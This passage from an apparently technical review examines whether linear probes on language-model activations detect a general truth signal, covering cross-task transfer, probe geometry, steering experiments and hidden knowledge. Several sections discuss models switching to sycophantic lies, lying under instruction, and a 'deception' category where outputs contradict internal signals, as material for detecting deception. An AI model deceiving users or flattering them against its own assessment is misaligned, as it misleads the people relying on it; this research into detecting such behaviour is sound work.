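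They didn't examine the models' own answers, which would help settle the question. A researcher could ask a model for a one-word verdict on each count or sum and compare its errors with the general probe's. If the probe fails mostly on statements that the model also gets wrong, the model probably hasn't finished the calculation. If the probe fails on statements that the model reliably judges correctly, then the model is using information that the general direction doesn't capture, and the signal fails Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity test. The researcher could also let the model write out the intermediate results first and check whether the probe becomes more accurate.

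The probe's scores could provide further evidence if researchers reported them alongside the AUROC. A model that hasn't finished a sum should be unsure of the answer, so a probe that measured its credence would give scores near 0.5. Scores near 0 for true sums and near 1 for false ones would be much harder to attribute to an unfinished calculation.

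## Truth across subjects and kinds of statement

A probe trained on sums can classify simple sentences about cities, so a model may represent truth in much the same way for both. If it did so for every kind of statement, a single probe could work for all of them. If each kind had its own signal, researchers would have to train a new probe on new labelled examples for each, and the model would fail Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity test. There is evidence for both possibilities.

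### Separate directions for separate tasks

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, argue that there are many signals of truth. They gave the chat model Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct questions from seven datasets. Three covered general knowledge, one comprehension of short passages, one biology, and two arithmetic and maths word problems. Another language model marked each answer right or wrong, and the researchers trained a separate logistic probe for each dataset to predict that mark from the activation at the end of the answer.

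The three general-knowledge probes worked on one another's datasets. The biology and maths probes mostly failed outside their own subjects, which agrees with earlier results by Orgad and colleagues (2025). Probes trained on six datasets did much worse on the seventh than probes trained on the seventh itself. When the researchers adjusted the thresholds to keep wrong approvals reliably below 30% on an unseen task, the probes approved only 24% of the right answers.

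To explain these failures, Azizian and colleagues measured the angles between the probes' directions using cosine similarity:

$$\cos(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A\cdot w_B}{|w_A|\,|w_B|}$$

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Most pairs were below 0.5, and pairs with higher values tended to transfer better, with a correlation of 0.59. Azizian and colleagues call values below 0.5 near-orthogonal, but a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, well short of a right angle. Qwen's activations contain 3,584 numbers, and two random directions in a space of that size would typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. So probes with a cosine of 0.4 are much more similar than chance would predict.

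*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports smaller cosines between directions from science exam questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA. In the five models tested, no pair has a cosine above 0.31, and in Llama-3.1-8B all the cosines are between −0.10 and 0.10.

Azizian and colleagues also trained probes with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, then checked which of the 3,584 numbers each probe still used. Most pairs of probes overlapped by less than 15%. This is limited evidence that the probes detect different signals. When several numbers carry the same information, such a penalty may keep one and drop the rest almost arbitrarily, so two probes could use different numbers to detect the same signal.

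A larger problem is that these probes predict whether the model's output is correct, whereas the city probes predict whether an input statement is true. A probe might identify right answers to trivia questions by detecting how familiar a name is to the model, and right answers to maths problems by detecting a slip in the working. Neither method would work on the other task, even in a model with a single marker for truth. Most of the reported probes also use the last layer, although probes three-quarters of the way through the model gave similar results. Poulis and colleagues found that the best layer differs between tasks, so a comparison at one layer can understate what the tasks have in common.

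### Training on many datasets

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) first found a similar failure in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They trained a logistic probe on Llama-2-7B-chat using only TruthfulQA. The probe was 82% accurate on new questions from that dataset but averaged 54% on eight other datasets, hardly better than guessing.

They then trained probes on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task. They tested these probes on the same eight datasets, which came from three other kinds of task: short-answer questions, summaries and sentence completion. The table compares difference-of-means probes with two methods that use only the model's output.

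| Model | Asking the model whether the answer is right | Probability of the answer | Probe trained on 41 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 65% | 61% | 70% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 73% | 66% | 74% |
| Mistral-7B (base) | 59% | 64% | 77% |

Accuracy generally rose as the researchers added more kinds of task, but ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. This is consistent with a common signal, because varied data make a probe less likely to rely on features that match the labels in only one dataset, while more examples of the same kind do not.

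Training probes on varied data only partly restored their ability to generalize, however. A logistic probe for Llama-2-7B-chat was 69% accurate on the unseen tasks, compared with 79% when its training data included examples from the test datasets. GPT-4 wrote many of the false answers, so a probe could have learned to detect GPT-4's style.

The design also makes it hard to conclude that the probes found one signal. Liu and colleagues tested each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, selected the best ones for each training dataset and joined their outputs into one long list. The hyperplane in their title is the flat boundary that a linear probe draws between true and false in the space of these combined outputs. The probe could therefore be adding up separate signals from several specialised heads.

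A probe can transfer well between two subjects even if they don't share a truth signal. *Rift* (2026) reports that probes for lying in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct transferred perfectly between subjects, but notes that they may have detected the template that all the lies shared. In other cases, researchers can rule out surface wording as the explanation. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes a classifier that used only the words of each sentence. After training on sentences about cities and their negations, it was 50% accurate on negated Spanish translations, where Marks and Tegmark's probes had reached 96% and 99% in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models.

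### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* offers a way to reconcile these findings. Ying and colleagues propose that some directions in a model's activations mark truth in almost every domain, some in only one, and others fall in between. They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, starting with five kinds of truth.

| Kind | Counted as true | Counted as false |
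|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. | A triangle has four sides. |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes. |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. | Peter Pan cannot fly. |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong. | Telling a jury the correct information is wrong. |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 statements for each of the first four kinds. It made the false ones in several ways, such as adding "not", changing a number or substituting a wrong name. The researchers presented each of these statements as the probed model's reply to "Please tell me a fact". The ethical examples came from an existing dataset. The logistic probes used the average activation across the reply at layer 33.

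The researchers also built a set of sycophantic lies. They asked the model exam questions in science, maths and medicine and recorded its answers. They then asked again, adding a short biography of the user, such as a Stanford physics professor, and the answer this user preferred. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the reply as a lie. They paired each lie with an honest case that used the same question and biography, but in which the user preferred the model's original answer. The model agreed with the user in both cases, so a probe couldn't separate them just by detecting agreement. The model switched 8.5% of the time, and less often when its original answer was confident or correct.

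In the other lying set, called expectation-inverted, the model was prompted to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Each reply was a true or false sentence from Azaria and Mitchell's data. Since the user expected falsehoods, Ying and colleagues counted the false sentences as honest and the true ones as lies.

Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. Probes trained on one of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the others, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on the two lying sets. Probes trained on the lying sets did poorly on the five kinds of truth, and the one trained on expectation-inverted lies had an AUROC of only about 0.28 there. But a single probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each domain as the best probe trained on a single domain.

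The fictional statements make it less clear that the shared signal tracks truth about the world, because a statement like "Peter Pan can fly" is true only in the story. The probes may instead detect whether a statement matches what the model learned from its training text, as in the small network that Ravfogel and colleagues studied.

A probe that detected only literal truth would have an AUROC near 0 on expectation-inverted lies, because the labels in this set are reversed. The poor score of 0.55 suggests that the instruction to pretend disrupted the signal the probe relied on. If the jointly trained probe works on both this set and ordinary facts, it must treat "Paris is in France" as honest in one context and as a lie in another, so it detects something closer to honesty, as Ying and colleagues define it, than to truth.

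The sycophantic cases may not all be lies, either. If a physics professor says the answer is D, a model that was leaning towards A might reasonably conclude D is more likely. A probe for belief should then score D as true, and what looks like failed transfer would be an accurate reading. Ying and colleagues kept only cases in which the model had given its original answer a probability above 50%, and got similar results when they kept only those it had originally answered correctly. These restrictions make a change of mind less likely but don't rule it out. Researchers could check by repeating the experiment with users who claim no expertise, since their opinions would be weaker evidence.

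### Why perpendicular probes can agree

Ying and colleagues' probes often had ordinary cosines near zero even when they transferred well. An activation in Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 numbers, but in their data most of the variation lay along fewer than 100 directions. Along the others, activations hardly vary, so a probe's weights there have almost no effect on its verdicts. An ordinary cosine still counts those weights in full. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together:

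$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

Suppose an activation has two numbers that vary independently, the first with a variance of 9 and the second with a variance of 1. The probe directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their ordinary cosine is 0. Their weighted similarity is

$$\frac{9-1}{\sqrt{9+1}\,\sqrt{9+1}}=0.8$$

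The two probes disagree about the second number, but their scores depend mostly on the first.

For Llama-3.3-70B, the weighted measure had an $R^2$ of 0.98 in predicting how well a probe would transfer, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. In simulations, the weighted measure's $R^2$ was always above 0.95, while the ordinary cosine's fell as low as 0.01.

This is less surprising than it sounds. A linear probe's score is $w\cdot h$, sometimes plus a constant, so the weighted similarity is exactly the correlation between two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe is nearly perfect on those data, any probe whose scores correlate closely with its scores must also do well. The measure therefore comes close to restating that the probes agree, and doesn't explain why the model's activations allow them to agree. But it does show that a low ordinary cosine is poor evidence of separate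 truth signals. This undermines the geometric part of Azizian and colleagues' argument, though their probes also failed in direct tests of transfer.

### Removing directions one at a time

Two probes can agree on a dataset and still use partly different information. To separate what domains share from what is specific to one of them, Ying and colleagues removed directions from the activations and checked what a new probe could still learn. They trained a probe on all the domains, including three existing tests of deception, and took its direction $v$, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from every activation:

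$$h' = h-(h\cdot v)\,v$$

A new probe can't use the direction $v$, so it has to use one at right angles to it. Repeating this process gave five general directions. The first one's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a test in which a model lies about insider trading. The later ones also did well across domains, so even the general signal isn't confined to one direction.

The researchers next removed directions that only some of the domains shared. Finally, they used what was left to train probes on one domain at a time. Most of these probes were still accurate on their own domain but close to chance on the others.

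These leftover directions may represent a kind of truth specific to one domain or reflect quirks of the dataset. For example, Gemini might have phrased false definitions differently from true ones. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that machine-written statements can introduce such features. A classifier that used only the wording, like the one in *How High Is 0.6?*, would show how much of the accuracy comes from phrasing.

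In another experiment, Ying and colleagues removed everything that let a linear probe separate true from false statements of one kind, then trained new probes on the other four kinds. The new probes were still almost perfect on their own kinds. This rules out the simplest version of the single-signal view for this model, because if a single direction carried truth for all five kinds, removing it would have ruined the new probes.

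The removal damaged some of the transfer between the remaining domains but left other transfer intact, depending on which domain the researchers had removed and which they had used for training. They fitted a mathematical model to estimate how much of the signal each possible group of domains shared. The model attributed most of the signal to groups of three to six domains, such as ethical, definitional and logical statements, and little to directions that were universal or specific to one domain.

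### Base models and chat models

Chat training seems to cause part of the gap between sycophantic lies and other falsehoods. Ying and colleagues compared base and chat versions of the same models. They trained probes on four of the five kinds of truth (all but ethical) and tested the probes on sycophantic lies.

| Model | AUROC in the base model | AUROC in the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |
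| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |

A smaller Llama model showed the same pattern. In two Qwen2.5 models, the directions for sycophancy and for other kinds of truth diverged only when the researchers used a much stronger penalty on large weights, so the effect depends partly on how they trained the probe.

Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The comparison can't establish that, because chat training changes many things at once and could independently increase sycophancy and move the directions apart. Even in the base models, an AUROC of 0.74 is too low for reliable detection.

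### A common direction or a blend

Two domains may share a truth direction even when a probe trained on one fails on the other. Probes trained only on affirmative sentences failed on negated ones even in models that had a general truth direction. Ying and colleagues make the same point about sycophancy. A probe trained only on facts may combine a general direction with others that work only for facts.

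The success of joint training doesn't show that a common direction exists, either. Suppose that seven domains have truth directions $u_1,\dots,u_7$, each of length 1 and all at right angles to one another. In domain $k$, a true statement has the activation $\mu_k+u_k$ and a false one $\mu_k-u_k$, where $\mu_k$ is the domain's average. The domains have no truth signal in common, but a probe can add up their directions:

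$$w=u_1+u_2+\dots+u_7, \qquad w\cdot(h-\mu_k)=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if true}\\ -1 & \text{if false}\end{cases}$$

The other six directions contribute nothing to the score, so the blended probe is right in all seven domains. With normally distributed noise in the activations, with a standard deviation of 0.25 along each direction, its AUROC would still be about 0.98 in each of those domains. In an eighth domain with its own direction, the AUROC would be 0.5.

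Ying and colleagues suggest that their universal directions may be combinations of domain-specific ones. Several tests could help distinguish such a combination from a single direction shared across domains.

| Test | Expected result with a common direction | Expected result with a blend |
|---|---|---|
| Train on every domain except one, then test on that one | The probe works | The probe is at chance, unless the domain resembles one used in training |
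| Add more unrelated domains to the training data | The probe improves on the missing domain | Little changes |
| Remove whatever marks truth in one domain | Transfer among the others gets worse | The others are unaffected |

For ordinary factual statements, these tests suggest that many domains share a truth signal, alongside more specific ones. Probes for the five kinds of truth transfer to one another, and removing one kind disrupts some of that transfer. Liu and colleagues' probes did better on unseen tasks when trained on more kinds of task, though some of the added tasks may have resembled the test tasks.

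The results for sycophantic lies look more like a blend. Probes trained on four kinds of truth scored only 0.62 on these lies in the 70-billion-parameter chat model, and the joint probe did well only when its training data included sycophantic examples. The three existing deception tests can't resolve this question, because probes trained on ordinary facts already transferred to some of them.

In another test, Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven of their datasets did about as well as the sum of seven separately trained probes. They argue that the sum would have done worse if the probes had overlapped much, because their directions would have interfered with one another. But directions interfere only when they partly oppose one another. If every probe contained the same common part $c$, the sum would contain $7c$, and the parts specific to each probe would matter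 less. A blend would produce their result, but a shared signal could too.

Models might also have a common truth signal that no single direction at one layer can capture. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) suggests that the direction that marks truth during reasoning depends on the type of step, such as planning or recalling a fact. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Imezadelajara and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on how activations change across all the layers. After training on one dataset, it transferred to other tasks better than linear probes did. But more flexible classifiers don't always help. Azizian and colleagues combined 16 small neural networks with a component that chose among them for each input, and this did no better than a linear probe on unseen tasks.

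Researchers could test the blend explanation for sycophancy by training probes on more and more other domains, including other kinds of lying, but no sycophantic examples. If the AUROC on sycophantic lies rose steadily from 0.62, that would be evidence of a common direction that narrower training had missed. If it stayed at 0.62 until researchers added sycophantic examples, the joint probe would probably be a blend. Steering could provide separate evidence, and Ying and colleagues tried it with general and specific directions.

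## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Herrmann and Levinstein's use test requires a truth signal to affect a model's output in the way a belief would. Marks and Tegmark's steering changed whether LLaMA-2 labelled Spanish translations "TRUE" or "FALSE", but steering could do that just by making one of the two words more likely. The evidence would be stronger if steering also changed the model's output on tasks that depend on a fact but don't involve judging whether it is true.

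Suppose a prompt mentions that Mill Bridge is closed and asks for the quickest route across town. A researcher shifts the truth signal for "Mill Bridge is closed" towards falsehood. If the signal works as the model's belief, the suggested route should now cross the bridge. The table compares this with three other possible effects of the shift.

| What the direction does | Reply to "Is the bridge closed?" | Reply to "What is the quickest route?" |
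|---|---|---|
| Works as the model's belief | No | A route over the bridge |
| Only makes "no" more likely | No | A route that avoids the bridge, as before |
| Makes the model more cautious | I'm not sure | Advice to check the traffic news |
| Disrupts the model's processing | Could be anything | A confused route |

Only the result in the first row is evidence of belief, and the first question alone can't distinguish it from the second row. A large enough push in any direction can change what a model writes, so researchers need to compare the effect of the probe's direction with that of random directions of the same length, and check that the model still does well on unrelated tasks. Mendozza and Søgaard found that steering reliably changed models' later behaviour, but a reliable change could belong to any of the first three rows.

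### Steering free answers

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) steered models, mainly LLaMA-7B, as they generated free-form answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA.

They first attached each of the benchmark's true and false answers to its question, which gave 5,918 pairs, and trained a separate linear probe on the output of every attention head. Many of these probes were no better than chance, but the best was 83.3% accurate. The researchers chose the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. For each one, they computed the difference-of-means direction $\theta$. As the model wrote, they added this direction to the head's output $o$ at every new token:

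$$o' = o + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along the direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. After trying several values, they chose $\alpha = 15$.

The table also includes Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of LLaMA-7B trained further to follow instructions. Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models rated the written answers, one for truth and the other for informativeness, and the combined score is the product of the two ratings. In the multiple-choice version, a model scores a point if it gives a true answer a higher probability than the false ones.

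| Model | True answers | Combined score | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% → 49.1% | 30.5% → 43.5% | 25.7% → 25.9% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% → 66.6% | 32.5% → 65.1% | 27.8% → 31.9% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% → 88.6% | 51.5% → 74.0% | 33.3% → 38.9% |

The choice of direction mattered. In a separate comparison on LLaMA-7B, random directions raised the combined score from 30.5% to 31.2%, while the difference-of-means directions raised it to 42.3%. The same directions also helped a little on other benchmarks. For example, LLaMA-7B's accuracy at choosing between a true and a false answer to real Google searches rose from 46.6% to 51.3%.

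Some of the gain came from less informative answers. A model can get a perfect truth score on TruthfulQA by always replying "I have no comment", and stronger steering made this reply more common. Vicuna's share of informative answers, calculated by dividing its combined score by its truth score, fell from 93% to 84%. Steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text, and Vicuna's perplexity roughly doubled, from 14 to 29. For LLaMA-7B, putting worked examples in the prompt gave a combined score of 49.5%, which was higher than with steering.

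LLaMA-7B's multiple-choice result also makes it hard to interpret the gain as a change of belief. If steering had made the model more confident of the facts, it should have ranked true answers higher. Their ranking hardly changed, although the share of true written answers rose by more than 17 percentage points. When Li and colleagues used more of the questions to find the directions, the multiple-choice score rose to 28.8%, still a much smaller gain than in the written answers. Much of the effect may therefore have been on how the model answered, as in the third row of the bridge table.

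The push was also very large, at 15 standard deviations. If a head's activations are roughly normally distributed and its probe is 83.3% accurate, the averages for true and false answers are less than two standard deviations apart, so the push takes the head's output far beyond anything a true answer would produce. Marks and Tegmark's push was easier to interpret because they scaled it to turn the average false statement into the average true one.

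The researchers added the same vector for every question, so they didn't change any particular belief. They may have changed what kind of text the model was writing. In the small network that Ravfogel and colleagues studied, the truth signal marks whether a text has been reliable so far, and the network relies more on its stored facts in reliable texts. Pushing a signal like that towards "true" could produce more truthful answers on every subject. The model would then be using a truth signal, but one about the text as a whole rather than particular subjects such as mirrors or the shape of the Earth.

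There are also doubts about what TruthfulQA measures. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it covers only one aspect of truthfulness, the avoidance of common misconceptions. *Correctness Is a Direction* later used 50 TruthfulQA questions to find a direction in each of five chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. These directions picked out the true answer 72% to 81% of the time, versus 29% to 40% for the models' own probabilities. But directions found using science exam questions gained only 5 to 13 percentage points on TruthfulQA in the three smallest models.

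The paper concludes that models represent factual correctness separately from "calibrated truthfulness", meaning answers that aren't overconfident. A simpler possibility is that the benchmark's true answers have a recognisable style, since they often correct a false assumption or decline to comment. Steering the model towards that style would raise its score without drawing on more knowledge. This explanation doesn't account as easily for the gain on Google searches, but that gain was much smaller.

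### Specific and general directions

The steering test in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* left less room for style, because the answers were short and already written. Ying and colleagues took 1,024 factual questions from a benchmark called SimpleQA Verified. They paired each right answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, taken from a different question. They then measured how strongly Llama-3.1-8B preferred the right answer:

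$$\text{gap}=\log P(\text{right}\mid\text{question})-\log P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{question})$$

Next they added a truth direction to the output of the feed-forward step at layer 15 and measured the gap again. They tried 14 domain-specific directions and a general one.

The specific directions widened the gap by 0.05 on average, and the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. Because the gap is a difference of logarithms, adding 0.05 multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by $e^{0.05}$, or about 1.05. If the right answer was three times as probable as the wrong one before steering, it would be 3.15 times as probable with a typical specific direction and 2.80 times with the general one, so the model would still prefer it either way.

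Steering had almost no effect on the questions where the model had favoured the wrong answer. On the 10% of questions where it was most confident of the right answer, the specific directions widened the gap between the two answers by about 0.10, and the general direction narrowed it by about 0.11. The directions that widened the gap strengthened preferences the model already had, making the wrong answer less probable without changing the probability of the right one.

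Ying and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference between the directions. One is that the general direction had to work for sycophantic lies as well as for facts, while the test involved only facts. This fits the finding that the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. The other is that the general direction may be a blend of specific ones, and the model may use only those. Adding the blend to the activations would then push the model in several directions at once, some of them unhelpful. Ying and colleagues conclude that general directions may be good enough for monitoring a model but not for controlling it.

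The effects are too small to settle whether the general direction is a blend. They come from one layer and one steering strength, and changes of this size are hard to interpret without knowing the effect of random directions. Ying and colleagues also multiplied each direction by −2 before adding it, so the comparison depends on which end of each direction they had treated as true. Because the wrong answers came from other questions, many were probably answers the model would never have given. The model's usual mistakes, such as "BMW" for the maker of the Volvo B58, would make a better test. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their effects are modest and don't reliably change the model's answers.

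Marks and Tegmark's directions moved LLaMA-2's verdicts most of the way from false to true, a much larger effect than in these results. The two experiments used different models, directions and measures, which may explain the difference. Models may also use a truth signal when they judge a statement but hardly use it when they recall a fact.

### When the probe and the output disagree

Researchers can also look for cases where a probe is right and the model's output is wrong. If the model uses the signal, these cases need explaining, and some researchers have compared them to deception. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) found that most had causes other than deception.

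They studied two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions with two possible answers: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions from web searches), SciQ (science exam questions) and CREAK (true and false claims). For each question, they compared the model's output probabilities with those of a linear probe on its last layer. They sorted the disagreements into three types, which they illustrate with the question "Is Sting a police officer?". The percentages here are invented.

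- **Confabulation** is a confident wrong output when the probe is unsure. The model might give "yes" a probability of 90% while the probe gives "no" 55%.
- **"Deception"**, which they put in quotation marks, is a confident wrong output when the probe is confidently right. The probe might give "no" 95%.
- **Heterogeneity** means that the probe does better on some questions and the output on others.

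In the first case, the probe's answer is scored as correct even though the probe barely favours it. Calling this hidden knowledge would be misleading, because the activations may encode little more than the model's uncertainty. The probes were indeed much better calibrated than the outputs, except on SciQ, where the outputs were also reasonably well calibrated. The table gives the accuracies for GPT-J.

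| Questions | Model's output | Probe | Weighted average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

On BoolQ and SciQ, the probe and the output rarely disagreed confidently, and the output was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Averaging the two raised accuracy further on SciQ, so the output must have contained some information the probe missed. A model that knew the answers and concealed them would not produce this pattern.

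Only CREAK had a substantial number of "deception" cases, and the probe also made many errors on it. GPT-J's output was close to chance on CREAK, which may mean the prompt was poor. Liu and colleagues used one prompt for each dataset and think a better one would probably have changed the CREAK results substantially. Their "deception" category also requires only two conflicting probabilities. They point out that human deception involves a model of what someone else believes, and they don't claim that these language models have one.

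The comparison was also uneven because the probes had been trained on many labelled examples and the models had not. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL itself on questions with correct answers, its output beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but trailed it by 1.7 on BoolQ. Part of a probe's advantage may therefore come from learning the task.

### Choosing among a model's own answers

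In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test of the view that models encode answers they don't give. They had four Mistral and Llama 3 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answer each question many times, then used a probe to choose among the answers.

They first found that how well a probe works depends on which token it is applied to. In a reply such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the signal is strongest at the token that completes "Hartford". On TriviaQA questions, a probe applied at the last token of the answer in Mistral-7B-Instruct's replies had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 at the end of the reply. The best score based on the model's output probabilities had an AUROC of 0.75.

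They then sampled 30 replies to each question and took the one the probe scored highest. The table compares this choice with two others for Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA. The standard reply is the one the model gives when the software always picks the most probable next token.

| What the 30 replies were like | Standard reply | Most frequent reply | Probe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 63% | 67% | 71% |
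| Mostly right | 88% | 99% | 89% |
| Split between a right and a wrong answer | 32% | 50% | 78% |
| Mostly the same wrong answer, but right at least once | 11% | 0% | 53% |
| Over ten different answers, at least one right | 23% | 38% | 56% |

One question in the fourth row asked which town in south-east Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000. The model answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once, but the probe chose "Blaenavon", which is correct.

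The 53% exaggerates the probe's advantage because of how the researchers grouped the questions. Every question in that group has a dominant wrong answer, so choosing the most frequent reply must score zero, and a method that often departs from the majority will look good. Where the majority is right, the same tendency lowers the probe's score by ten percentage points. Over all questions, the probe beats choosing the most frequent reply by four points, and for the Mistral base model it did slightly worse than the standard reply. The probes' performance also depended on the task, and Orgad and colleagues found that on other datasets they rarely did better than the model's output probabilities.

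### Answers that the model never gives

Gekhman and colleagues, in whose Volvo example the right answer never appeared in 1,000 samples, set out to measure how common such cases are. They pair right answers with wrong ones and measure a model's knowledge of a fact by $K$, the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranks the right answer higher. Knowledge is hidden if some method that uses the activations gives a higher average $K$ than any method that uses only the output. Knowledge is perfect when $K=1$, meaning that every right answer ranks above every wrong one.

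They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on questions about people's spouses, makers of products, record labels and authors of books. The probe had the highest average $K$ for every model and type of question, and its advantage over the best output-based method averaged 40%. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong, so the researchers added the right answer to the list. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it in any of the 1,000 samples.

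This is less surprising when there are few wrong answers. A random ranking would put one right answer above four wrong ones a fifth of the time, but above 99 wrong ones only once in a hundred. Chance could explain some of these cases, but it wouldn't give the probe a consistent advantage across all the models and types of question. The probe also can't have been favouring answers that the model was likely to write, since the model was very unlikely to write the right answers in these cases.

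The practical benefit was small because a probe can't choose an answer that isn't among the samples. Averaged over the three models, the standard answer was right 21.2% of the time, and the answer the probe chose from 1,000 samples was right 23.7% of the time. If the missing right answers had been added to the samples, the probe's choice would have been right 32.0% of the time.

These results don't prove that the knowledge was hidden from every output, because the definition covers all possible output-based methods and Gekhman and colleagues tried only three. Their best method was to ask the model whether a given answer was correct and take its probability for "True". In Llama, this came fairly close to the probe, and a better question might reduce the gap further. To an interpretationist, a model that never gives an answer but accepts it when asked behaves inconsistently, much like a person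 who can't recall a name but recognises it at once. Whether that counts as knowing depends on which behaviour gets more weight.

### When the signal becomes available

The researchers obtained the probe's score for "Volvo Buses" by attaching that answer to the question and running Gemma again. The activation they probed did not exist when Gemma was choosing the first word of its own answer, "BMW", so the score doesn't show that Gemma had a signal in favour of "Volvo Buses" and failed to use it. Orgad and colleagues likewise took their strongest readings at the answer itself. Both studies show that a model can evaluate an answer already in the text, but neither shows that the model had the right answer available when it wrote a wrong one.

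Orgad and colleagues found that before Mistral-7B-Instruct had written anything, a probe on the last token of the question predicted with an AUROC of 0.76 whether the model's answer would be right. This signal could reflect how familiar the subject is to the model, and it needn't contain the answer. The model might use it to decide whether to answer, but not to choose between answers such as "Caerleon" and "Blaenavon".

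The timing would also help explain why truth directions affect verdicts so much more than recall. A model asked to judge a statement has already read it, so a signal about whether the statement is true can affect the verdict, but a model recalling a fact has no complete statement to evaluate until it has written one.

Larger models might connect the two processes better, but there is little evidence either way. Gekhman et al. tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters because their method requires a lot of computation. Li et al., Ying et al. and Orgad et al. also used models of similar size when they steered outputs or selected answers. Training probably matters too, since the gap between probe and output was much larger for Gemma than for Llama, a model of similar size. Outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on the leading closed models because they can't access the activations.

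Researchers could test whether the signal has any effect once it is available by studying models that reason in writing before they answer. Such a model might write "BMW" in its reasoning and then either accept it or check it. Researchers could see whether a low probe score at "BMW" predicts that the model will reconsider, and whether raising the score makes it keep the answer. Changing the model's activations by the same amount in a random direction should not have this effect. If the experiment worked, it would show that the signal guides what the model does next, even when nobody has asked it to judge whether the answer is true.

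## Whether the signal holds across prompts, roles and training

A truth signal could guide what a model writes and still be too unstable to count as a belief. Someone who believes that Mill Bridge is closed still believes it when the conversation turns to football, or when she reads the part of a character who drives across it in a play. She should stop believing it when she sees traffic on the bridge. If a probe detects belief, its output for a statement should likewise change with the evidence, but not with the topic of conversation or the role the model is playing.

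A probe's verdict on the same statement can change because the preceding text adds a premise, because an instruction or conversation gives the model a role, or because further training alters its weights. A new premise is often a good reason to change one's mind, but being given a role is not. Training is harder to judge, because documents containing a claim may provide evidence for it or only repeat it.

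### New premises

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured how a preceding sentence changes a probe's output. In some prompts, the model is told that it is looking at a picture, which it can't see, and that "Four children are playing in some water" correctly describes it. The probe then scores the statement "The children are wet". Other prompts contain a school science question, such as whether New York's days are shortest in December or June, and premises such as "New York is located in the northern hemisphere", followed by one of the answers.

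If $p(h)$ is the probe's probability for a statement alone and $p(h;q)$ its probability after the premise $q$, then

$$\text{premise effect}=p(h;q)-p(h)$$

This should be positive for a premise that supports the statement, negative for one that contradicts it and zero for an irrelevant one. If the prompt calls a supporting premise incorrect, a model could reasonably respond in two ways. If it accepts that label, the probability should return to $p(h)$ or fall below it. If it relies on its own assessment of the premise instead, it should ignore the label.

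The table gives average probabilities for logistic probes on Llama-2-7B. Their training examples included premises that the prompt called correct.

| Statement | No premise | Premise called correct | Premise called incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture, follows from the premise | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Picture, contradicts the premise | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Science, follows from the premises | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
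| Science, contradicts the premises | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The figures without a premise average both kinds of statement together. Premises labelled correct in the prompt moved the verdict strongly in the right direction. But the model followed the word "incorrect" more closely for science than for pictures, when it should have done the opposite. It may know from training that New York is in the northern hemisphere, which would give it some reason to ignore a prompt that denies this. The prompt is its only source of information about the picture, yet "The children are wet" and similar statements still averaged 0.81 after the description supporting them was labelled incorrect. A probe trained without any premises had the same fault, with 0.67 after a description labelled correct and 0.71 after one labelled incorrect.

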